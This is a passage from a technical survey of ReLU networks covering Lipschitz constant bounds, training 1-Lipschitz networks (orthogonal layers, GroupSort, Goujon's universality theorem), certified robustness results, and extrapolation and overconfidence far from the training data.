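To prove that the Lipschitz constant of g is 1, we must use the positions of the switches. Branch and bound does this with the same split that gave the maximum of g earlier. The slope is 0 when the first unit is off. When it is on, the slope is 1 - 2s_2, which lies between -1 and 1. Bhowmick and colleagues' LipBaB applies branch and bound to whole networks, using intervals to bound the entries of the Jacobian in each branch.

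Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP starts from the mixed-integer program that verifiers use for a network's forward calculation, and adds the backward calculation that produces the gradient. Working back from the output, each step multiplies the gradient by a weight matrix and then multiplies each entry y by its unit's switch s. If y always lies between l and u, the product t = sy is equivalent to

ls ≤ t ≤ us and y - u(1 - s) ≤ t ≤ y - l(1 - s).

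If s = 0, the first pair of inequalities makes t zero, and if s = 1, the second pair makes t equal to y. The solver then maximises the size of the gradient over a bounded set of inputs. LipMIP measures input changes by the largest absolute value of their coordinates or by the sum of those absolute values, because these measures keep the problem linear, whereas using the Euclidean length of the gradient would make it quadratic.

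LipMIP returns a valid upper bound even if we stop it early, but that bound may be looser than the product bound. Exact search is therefore most useful for small networks and for checking how loose the bounds from faster methods are.

### Bounds near one input

On a small set of inputs, many units cannot switch between active and inactive. If the set lies inside a single activation region, the network's local Lipschitz constant there is the norm of that region's Jacobian. On a slightly larger set, perhaps only a few units can switch, which makes the bound much easier to tighten.

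Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extend the linear bounds used in verification to the Jacobian. They first find the range of each unit's input over a small box. A unit that is always on in the box passes the gradient back unchanged, and one that is always off blocks it. If a unit could be on or off, a gradient entry y becomes a value between 0 and y. When y itself could be positive or negative, they enclose the possible results between two straight lines, which keeps more information than the fixed intervals used by the earlier method RecurJac. If time remains, they split the units that could be on or off into separate cases for each state.

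They compared methods on small fully connected networks with 16 inputs, measuring changes by the largest coordinate. With 32 units per hidden layer, the exact local constant was 12.13. Their method gave 12.28 without branching, and the product bound was 24.31. Wider networks were harder:

| Method | Bound, width 64 | Time, width 64 | Bound, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 33.02 | 0.01 s | 49.39 |
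| LipMIP, stopped early | 102.64 | 1,000 s | 456.89 |
| LipSDP, converted from Euclidean distance | 27.27 | 103 s | no result |
| LipBaB, stopped early | 30.59 | 63 s | 73.71 |
| RecurJac | 20.25 | 17 s | 47.23 |
| Shi and colleagues, no branching | 17.45 | 6 s | 35.66 |
| Shi and colleagues, with branching | 16.30 | 14 s | 28.69 |

The comparison is unfair to LipSDP, because converting its Euclidean bound multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs.

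Their method also worked on convolutional networks, but the bounds were still very large. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average bound was about 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million for RecurJac's relaxation and 365 million for the product bound. A bound of 1.05 million allows a score to change by up to about 1,000 when every input value changes by 0.001, so it is too loose to certify a typical classifier's predictions.

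Bounds on the Jacobian can show the direction of a change as well as limit its size. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, then varied one feature at a time over its whole range. If the gradient entry for that feature stays positive throughout, the score must rise with the feature. They proved this for working hours in 98% of the 100 test cases and for age in 40%. With RecurJac, the figures were 95% and 32%.

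Semidefinite methods have since become local too. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, start with a ball around an input and run its centre through the network. At each layer, they use each unit's input value at the centre and a Lipschitz bound to find a range for that input. The ReLU's slope is 1 if the range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. Only the remaining units need the looser assumption that the slope lies between 0 and 1. If the slope of every unit in a layer is known, the layer is affine and they merge it with the next one.

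The values at the centre depend on the biases, so the local method can avoid some of the looseness of a global semidefinite bound. For example, on the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, the first unit of g is always on and the second is always off, so the slope is exactly 1, whereas LipSDP's global bound is 2.

Xu and Sivaranjani report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods and gives tighter bounds than global methods. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre. Their results use Euclidean distance, so they can't be compared directly with the table above. Kuang and colleagues also point to October 2026 work by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, which combines a semidefinite bound with an exponential-time search to reduce some of the looseness caused by ignoring biases.

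A local bound is valid only inside the set for which we computed it. To certify an image, we choose a radius r and find a bound L for the ball of that radius around the image. The certified distance is then the smaller of r and margin/(√2 L). A small r limits this distance, but increasing r leaves more units undecided and makes L grow, so we may have to try several values of r to find the best one.

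### Choosing a method

For a network with only a few inputs, we can list all the regions in a bounded domain and take the largest Jacobian norm. Tools such as Hyperlyve can list the regions, and computing the norm of one small matrix per region adds little work. With more inputs but only tens of hidden units, LipMIP or LipBaB may still find the exact constant.

Global semidefinite bounds suit fully connected networks with up to a few hundred units per layer, especially when the inputs have no fixed limits or the network feeds its output back into itself. Rescaling is worth trying first because it takes little compute and may give a good enough bound. For local bounds, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend their fastest version when an answer is needed immediately and their most accurate one for safety certification. The most accurate version's running time grows linearly with depth, so the time taken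 by the first layer gives a rough estimate for the rest.

For large convolutional networks, the practical options are usually the product bound and linear bound propagation. If neither is tight enough, developers can train a new network to have a small product bound. If they only need to know whether an image's label can change within a given distance, they can use a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN, which can check this without computing a Lipschitz constant.

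Gradients at sampled inputs are useful alongside any of these methods because the norm of the Jacobian at any input not on a boundary between regions is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a search finds a gradient of norm 15 and a proof gives an upper bound of 18, the true constant lies between them, and a better method could lower the upper bound by at most a sixth.

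## What does it cost to train a network under a Lipschitz constraint?

Ordinary training rarely produces a small product bound, but developers can enforce one by keeping the spectral norm of every weight matrix at 1 or less. The network is then 1-Lipschitz, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. To allow a constant of up to K, developers can multiply the network's output by K.

The constraint slows training slightly and lowers accuracy. For years, researchers blamed much of the lost accuracy on the ReLU, which seemed unable to represent even simple 1-Lipschitz functions under the constraint. A theorem from November 2026 shows that constrained ReLU networks can approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions, given enough layers. The loss must therefore have another cause, such as the networks' limited size or how developers train them.

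### Keeping every norm at 1

The simplest method, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. It controls only the largest singular value. Suppose a matrix stretches three perpendicular directions by factors of 10, 1 and 0.1. Dividing by 10 makes the factors 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so a signal in the second direction loses nine-tenths of its length in a single layer.

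An orthogonal matrix does not shrink vectors in any direction, because all its singular values are 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that in one important case, requiring orthogonality does not exclude any functions. If a network's weight matrices have norms at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, we can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function.

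A step of gradient descent usually makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so most methods use a formula that turns any matrix into a suitable one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, survey ten years of such formulas. In the Cayley transform, training adjusts an unconstrained square matrix θ, and the layer uses

W = (I - A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ - θᵀ.

Transposing A gives -A, so transposing I - A gives I + A. These factors cancel in WᵀW, leaving the identity, so W is orthogonal for every θ. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (-1, 0), then W rotates the plane by 90 degrees.

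Björck orthonormalisation starts from a matrix W with spectral norm at most 1 and repeatedly replaces it with W(I + (I - WᵀW)/2). Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 - s²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Anil and colleagues found that two or three steps were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end to enforce the bound tightly.

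Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), by Prach and Lampert, need neither an inverse nor repeated steps. They divide column i of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ, which always brings the spectral norm to 1 or less. For example, if θ has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rows of θᵀθ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the divisors are √2 and √3. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, so it meets the constraint without being orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) says that in practice these layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

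After training, developers can compute each W once and store it, which leaves an ordinary affine layer. If a layer is a convolution that wraps around the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, and developers can apply the Cayley formula to each matrix. But the layer then has to transform every image to frequencies and back, even after training.

Hu and colleagues avoid both the formulas and the convolutions. At each training step, they multiply an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation. This keeps the matrix orthogonal except for small errors, which they remove once per pass through the data. To combine neighbouring pixels, their network shifts some channels of the image by one position. They prove that a convolution that wraps around the edges and treats each channel separately preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, with or without a change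 of sign.

The extra computation is now modest. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% relative to unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, a constrained network from 2025 with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes.

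### How a ReLU loses slope

The network relu(x) + relu(-x) computes |x|, but each of its two layers has spectral norm √2. Dividing both layers by √2 satisfies the constraint but leaves |x|/2, which is half as steep. Extra layers can reduce this loss of slope, but Anil and colleagues prove that no ReLU network with spectral norms at most 1 computes |x| exactly.

To see why, we can follow the gradient backwards from the output. It starts as the last layer's row of weights, which has length at most 1. Each ReLU step then deletes the entries of units that are off, and each weight matrix preserves or reduces the length. Where the final gradient has length 1, the length must be 1 throughout, so the ReLU steps can delete only entries that are already zero. The gradient is then just the product of the weight matrices, which is the same at all such points. The network therefore cannot compute |x|,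 whose gradient is 1 on one side of zero and -1 on the other.

*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) sharpens this result by proving that a constrained ReLU network has at most one affine piece with full slope, and that the same holds for several other ways of measuring distance. The function can bend only if a unit that affects the output is off for some inputs, which removes part of the slope there. Later layers cannot amplify what is left.

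The effect also appears in training. Anil and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz limit of 10 to classify MNIST digits, and the steepest gradient they observed in the ReLU network was closer to 8. Tighter limits left more units on for most images. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were always on and so contributed no bends.

An unconstrained ReLU network easily fits |x|. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports the exact Lipschitz constants of networks trained on this function from 20 random starting points. Most were very close to 1, but the layer-by-layer product bound was too high by almost 200% on average. The difficulty is therefore finding weights that fit the function and also keep the product bound small.

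### Sorting instead of switching off

GroupSort, an activation that Anil and colleagues proposed, splits a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is MaxMin, the activation in Younger's planner, which puts the larger number of each pair first. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length when it passes back through the activation. With MaxMin, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x| exactly. The first layer sends x to (x, -x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, -|x|)/√2, and the last layer, with weights (1, -1)/√2, returns |x|.

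A GroupSort network is still piecewise affine. As with max pooling, we record the order of the numbers instead of which units are on, and the D matrices become permutation matrices. The activation in LipNeXt, which takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, is also piecewise affine. When it acts on half the coordinates, it equals MaxMin up to a rotation before and after.

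Anil and colleagues measured how much slope different activations lose with pairs of probability distributions on which a 1-Lipschitz function's average outputs can differ by at most 1. The function that achieves this maximum is a cone with slope 1 everywhere. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks achieved a difference of 0.49, MaxMin networks 0.88, and networks that sorted whole layers 1.00.

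Orthogonal weights also helped. In a similar test on real and generated MNIST digits, where higher is again better, switching from spectral normalisation to Björck orthonormalisation raised the score from 0.95 to 1.40 for a ReLU network and from 1.36 to 2.16 for a MaxMin network.

Another solution keeps the ReLU but changes the layer around it. Convex potential layers compute

x - (2/||W||²) W relu(Wᵀx + b),

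which is 1-Lipschitz for every W other than zero. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, this is x - 2relu(x) = -|x|, so changing the sign gives |x| exactly. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. This left plain ReLU networks, without residual connections, as the doubtful case.

### Goujon's theorem

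Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, settles that case for any number of outputs. Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs with d coordinates, and let f be a 1-Lipschitz map from K to vectors with m coordinates. Goujon proves that for every ε > 0, there is a plain ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose output differs from f by less than ε at every point of K. Distances are Euclidean throughout.

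The converse is easy, because every such network is 1-Lipschitz and so is any limit of 1-Lipschitz maps. The constraint therefore excludes no 1-Lipschitz map in the limit. Goujon developed the proof with help from a language model and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. A month earlier, Brau and colleagues had listed the case of several outputs as unknown.

The construction for |x| folds a line. It places each input x at the point (x, 0) in a plane, so the inputs form a horizontal line with a left arm and a right arm. It then raises both arms together, like the covers of a closing book, until they meet on the vertical axis. If no length were lost, each point would end at height |x|.

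The network raises the arms in J equal steps. At each step, it moves every point on the right arm to the nearest point on a slightly steeper line, then does the same on the left. Moving to the nearest point on a line at an angle θ multiplies the distance from the centre by cos θ, so the final height is

cos(90°/J)^J × |x|.

Two steps give 0.5|x|, ten give 0.88|x| and a hundred give 0.988|x|. Halving the angle roughly quarters the loss per step but only doubles the number of steps, so the total loss shrinks towards zero.

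Each of these moves is a projection onto a half-space. It leaves points on one side of a line where they are and moves the others to the nearest point on the line. One hidden layer can do this on a bounded set by rotating the plane so that the line is perpendicular to one axis, limiting the coordinate along that axis to at most β, and rotating back. A ReLU can apply the limit because min(t, β) = β - relu(β - t). The other coordinate passes through unchanged as relu(t + B) - B, with B large enough that t + B stays positive. Ten steps need 20 hidden layers of two units each, and every layer meets the constraint because rotations have norm 1.

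The general proof follows the same plan:

1. **Finite data.** Choose finitely many samples so that every point of K is within ε/3 of one. It is enough for the network to be within ε/3 of f at the samples, because between a point and its nearest sample neither f nor the network can change by more than ε/3.
2. **Small steps.** Start each sample x_i at (x_i, 0), in a space with d + m coordinates, and turn it gradually towards (0, f(x_i)). After k steps of angle θ, it is at (cos(kθ) x_i, sin(kθ) f(x_i)), multiplied by (cos θ)^k.
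3. **Proximal maps.** Each step is a proximal map, which sends a point v to the point u that minimises φ(u) + ||u - v||²/2. Here φ is a maximum of affine functions, one for each sample. If Δ is the difference between two points before a proximal map and Δ' the difference afterwards, then ||Δ'||² ≤ Δ'·Δ. A single turn of 90 degrees would make the right-hand side zero and so collapse the points together. A turn of θ is possible if lengths shrink by cos θ.
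4. **Half-space projections.** The region above the graph of φ is an intersection of half-spaces, and after a suitable rescaling, projecting onto that region approximates the proximal map. Projecting onto the half-spaces in turn leads into the region, but not always to its nearest point. Goujon therefore mixes a little of the starting point back in after each round, which steers the sequence to the nearest point.

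Approximation errors cannot grow from one step to the next, because every later layer is 1-Lipschitz.

The theorem is consistent with the proof that constrained ReLU networks can't compute |x| exactly, because both arms of the folded function have slope below 1 for every finite J, and only the limit has slope 1. With this construction, approximating |x| to within 0.01 on [-1, 1] takes 123 steps, or 246 hidden layers, whereas a MaxMin network computes it exactly with one hidden layer.

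Goujon's theorem doesn't bound the depth or width of these networks or show that gradient descent can find them. It also depends on Euclidean distance, because the proof rotates coordinates. Neumayer and colleagues prove that ReLU networks cannot even approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions if we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference and constrain the weights to match.

The theorem answers the question Anil and colleagues left open of whether GroupSort networks with spectral norms at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Pairing each number with a constant 0 turns MaxMin into a ReLU, since max(t, 0) = relu(t), and the next layer can ignore the minimum. GroupSort networks can therefore compute any function that constrained ReLU networks can.

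Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, do control the size of the network, but under a looser constraint. Their version of the product bound uses the fact that relu(z) and relu(-z) are never both positive. For each layer, it takes the largest norm possible when at most one unit from each such pair is kept. For |x| this bound is 1, while the ordinary product bound is 2.

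They fix the width and a limit on this product, then increase the depth D. For sufficiently smooth functions of d inputs, the error falls at least as fast as D^(-s/d), up to logarithmic factors, where s measures smoothness. When s = d, doubling the depth roughly halves the error bound. The limit on the product need not be 1, so this result doesn't give a size for Goujon's networks.

### Accuracy and certified robustness

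The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at a distance r, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Most papers use distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, for pixel values between 0 and 1. These distances are small. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps.

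The table gives CIFAR-10 results collected by Hu and colleagues, in per cent. SLL is a refinement of convex potential layers, and LiResNet is a residual network that limits its Lipschitz constant through a penalty in training. The last two rows add images made by a diffusion model to the training data:

| Network | Year | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
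|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra images | 2025 | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
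| LipNeXt, extra images | 2026 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The best unconstrained classifiers exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, usually after training on far larger datasets, so the gap in plain accuracy between constrained and unconstrained networks has narrowed to a few points. The gap between plain and certified accuracy is much wider. Of the networks trained without extra images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at a distance of 0.42 but the lowest plain accuracy.

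ImageNet is harder. LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a distance of 0.14. BRONet, trained with extra images, classifies 52.3% correctly and certifies 40.7%. The best unconstrained classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a second version of LipNeXt for a distance of 1. It has 41.0% accuracy and certifies 22.4% of images at that distance, while LiResNet certifies 14.2%.

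LipNeXt also gives up some of the piecewise-affine structure. Near the end, it pools each channel by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values. This function is curved, so the full classifier isn't piecewise affine, although the layers before the pooling are.

Part of the remaining gap comes from a lack of data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network without adding training images, its accuracy rose but its certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images to the training set reversed the fall. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, further large gains would need enormous datasets.

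The certificates also depend on correct arithmetic. If the power method stops too early, it underestimates the spectral norm, which makes the certified radii too large. Small errors multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers had norm 1.01 instead of 1, the product bound would be 1.37 instead of 1. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors that Tobler and colleagues found in the published code for GloRo, an earlier certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

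### How much of the gap comes from the loss function?

Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz classifiers lose accuracy mainly because of how people train them. A 1-Lipschitz score can separate two classes along any boundary. One example is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, and it gives every input the largest possible certificate. They trained a 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged and nearly fractal curve, and the network fitted that distance closely.

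They blame the temperature τ, a factor that multiplies the score in the cross-entropy loss. Most software sets τ = 1. Suppose two images with opposite labels are 0.5 apart. The best scores a 1-Lipschitz network can give both are 0.25 and -0.25. At τ = 1, each image then has a loss of 0.58, only slightly below the 0.69 for a score of zero. Widening the margin of an image that is already correct therefore reduces the loss almost as much as fixing a mistake, so training may leave difficult images misclassified. At τ = 100, the loss at a margin of 0.25 is about 10^-11, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from mistakes and very small margins.

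As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, with misclassified points counted as having negative margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap. Between the two extremes, τ controls a trade-off between accuracy and certified radius.

A small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022 with well-chosen loss settings. This is higher than LipNeXt's 85.0% without extra images, but training for accuracy leaves smaller margins and therefore smaller certificates. The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt show a similar trade-off. They have the same architecture but different training settings, including the target distance, and their accuracies are 57.0% and 41.0%.

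This evidence supports Béthune and colleagues on plain accuracy, but it doesn't show that the right loss would make a network robust without losing accuracy. Whatever loss we use, a 1-Lipschitz network can certify two images with different labels at a radius r only if they are at least 2r apart. A function that separates the training images perfectly may still misclassify new ones.

### An activation without affine pieces

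A curved activation can also avoid the loss of slope, if the network doesn't need to be piecewise affine. Kuang and colleagues replace each number t with two numbers, cos t and sin t. As t increases, the point (cos t, sin t) moves around a circle at speed 1, so the activation never flattens out or stretches a small change. They also give each unit an adjustable radius λ by using λ cos(t/λ) and λ sin(t/λ), which keeps the speed at 1. The network is curved almost everywhere, so it has no activation regions to list or exact affine map to read off.

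Training adds a penalty proportional to the product bound. The penalty grows when the bound is above its target and shrinks when it is below. This pushes the weights towards versions of the function with a tighter product bound.

An experiment on MNIST compared the cosine-sine network with four kinds of constrained ReLU layer at ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100. The cosine-sine network had the lowest training loss at the seven largest limits, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. These differences had little effect on test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit.

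They also applied the same penalty to an ordinary ReLU network. At a limit of 10, the network's training loss was about ten times that of the best method. At the three largest limits, it had a lower loss than all four specially designed ReLU layers. A simple penalty on the product bound can therefore be enough for a ReLU network when the limit is large, though these results come from one easy dataset.

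The cosine-sine activation had a clearer advantage in compressing images. Kuang and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to reduce each MNIST digit to between 8 and 128 numbers and then reconstruct it, measuring distances with a norm learned along with the network. The standard linear method, principal component analysis, is already 1-Lipschitz. Compared with it, none of the piecewise affine networks, including those with MaxMin, reduced the training error by more than about 0.5%, whereas the cosine-sine network reduced it by 12% to 24%.

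## What do these networks do far from their training data?

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many polyhedra. If all of them were bounded, they could not cover the whole space, so some must extend to infinity. On each of these, the network applies a single affine map, however far the input is from the training data.

A ray from the origin is the set of points tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows from zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every such ray, after finitely many crossings between regions, enters one that it never leaves. This follows because regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. In the final region, the output is a constant plus t times a fixed slope, so it stays constant if the slope is zero and otherwise grows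 in magnitude without limit.

The final slope along v equals the output at v of the same network without its biases. The first layer turns tv into W_1 tv + b_1, which equals t(W_1 v + b_1/t). Since relu(tz) = t relu(z) for positive t, the factor t passes through every layer and each bias b becomes b/t, which goes to 0 as t grows. For example, removing the -1 from the three-unit network leaves relu(x1) + relu(x2), which equals 2 at (1, 1). The original network's final slope along (1, 1) is therefore 2, and its output is 2t - 1 once t passes 1/2. Along (-1, -1) the slope is 0 and the output stays at 0.

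### How soon the line straightens

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a ReLU network's predictions along a ray usually become nearly linear almost as soon as the ray leaves the training range, even though the last region might begin much further out. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time.

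They also proved a rate of convergence for networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights and learns by infinitely small gradient steps. Along any ray, the slope comes within ε of its final value once t is of order 1/ε. This can't be proved by counting linear regions, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many.

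Far from its training data, a ReLU network can match a target function only if that function is nearly straight along rays. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

A network can also extrapolate wrongly when the target is linear. For example, relu(x) fits y = x perfectly on positive inputs but returns 0 for every negative one. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same regime, a network learns a linear target everywhere as the training set grows, if the data come from a connected region that has points in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when they fixed one coordinate of the training data or restricted some coordinates to one sign.

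Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared activations by fitting x² between -3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues along roughly the line 6x - 9, so at x = 100 it gives about 591, while x² is 10,000. A sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks with saturating activations typically level off in this way. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that sigmoid and tanh networks with one input approach constants exponentially fast as the input moves away from zero.

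Like the ReLU network, the GELU network grew in both directions far from its training data, with slopes of 5.50 and -5.93. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but fitting a symmetric curve normally takes units that flatten out on opposite sides. Replacing ReLU with GELU therefore loses the exactly affine pieces without making the output bounded.

Rocha and colleagues also report that a ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates with essentially no error. This works because the target is piecewise affine and its only kink lies inside the training range. By contrast, a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth has no way to learn where the other 47 are.

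### Classifiers that become certain

Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier becomes highly confident far along almost every ray, with the softmax probability of some class approaching 1, provided that no region's affine map has the same coefficients for two classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and these keep growing because each score changes at its own rate in the last region the ray enters.

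Suppose two classes start with equal scores, which then separate by 0.1 per unit of distance. Confidence reaches 99.9% when the gap is 6.9, after 69 units. A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a "temperature", but a temperature of 10 only moves that point to 690 units.

The condition fails wherever every unit in a hidden layer outputs zero, because every score is then constant. Hein and colleagues think this is unlikely in a normally trained network, and it would exempt only the rays that eventually stay in such a region.

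They tested the prediction by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. They also tried a training method called ACET, which penalises confidence on noise images and on the worst images it can find near them:

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% confident after clipping, ordinary | Over 95% confident after clipping, ACET |
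|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns matter because the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits. Hein and colleagues therefore moved every out-of-range pixel back to the nearest valid value, and the ordinary networks nearly always stayed overconfident. ACET mostly fixed this for valid images, but scaling the inputs far enough still produced 99.9% confidence on every dataset.

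Later methods change the classifier itself. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and averages the predictions. Far from the training data, the scores and their standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so confidence levels off below 1, though it can still be too high. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the scores, and the classifier ends up maximally uncertain. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) obtains certified low confidence by training the classifier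 together with models of how probable an input is.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's values, plus a constant. The squares grow faster than the ordinary classes' affine scores, so no ordinary class can approach certainty. The new score is not piecewise affine, although the layers before it still are.

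Rashid and colleagues also point out that LayerNorm, unlike batch normalisation, keeps the scores bounded, which prevents confidence from approaching 1. However, bounded scores can still give overconfident predictions. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the scores gives 99.995% confidence.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not always large

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report results that seem to contradict all this. They gave image and text models inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. Across eight datasets, predictions tended to drift towards one constant, the best prediction to make without seeing the input. For ten equally common classes, that prediction assigns each class a probability of 10%.

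In the networks studied, unfamiliar inputs other than adversarial ones produced hidden vectors that lined up poorly with the next layer's weights. The signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output.

The two findings concern different kinds of distance. A sketch looks unlike a photograph, but its pixel values are no larger, while Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns a single input scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues' measurements are consistent with both findings. An ordinary MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 99% on digits and 46% on noise, but 100% on noise that they had altered to raise its confidence. An attacker can therefore overcome the tendency to drift towards a constant. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift the more dangerous failure in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than an absurdly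 large number.

### What one LayerNorm changes

LayerNorm rescales each vector by its own spread, so its outputs have limited length. If every path through a network passes through a LayerNorm, the later layers receive only a bounded set of vectors, and the final output stays bounded. But that bound depends on the weights and could be enormous. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, ask what happens after training. Their main theorems make these assumptions:

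- The network is fully connected and infinitely wide, and gradient descent on the squared loss runs until it converges.
- The activation acts on each unit separately, and multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k, for some fixed k above 1/2. For ReLU, k = 1.
- The kernel matrix of the training inputs, defined below, has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero.

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x') is the inner product of two gradients, those of the output at x and at x' with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x' changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network it stays fixed during training, and the trained output, averaged over random starting weights, is

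Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X holds the training inputs and y their labels. This is a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and each training input.

Without LayerNorm, a ReLU network's kernel value Θ(tx, x') grows in proportion to t for large t whenever x and x' are less than 90 degrees apart. If the network is trained on a single point x_1 with label 1, its average output at tx_1 is Θ(tx_1, x_1) / Θ(x_1, x_1), which grows without limit as t increases. Ziomek and colleagues use larger datasets whose inputs are all within 90 degrees of one another. They prove only that some datasets make the output grow without limit, because for certain labels the growing terms can cancel.

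With a LayerNorm anywhere in the network, the values entering it still grow with t, but so does the spread that it divides by. The two effects cancel in the kernel, so Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. If there are n training examples and no label is larger than M in absolute value, the average output is at most

nCM/λ

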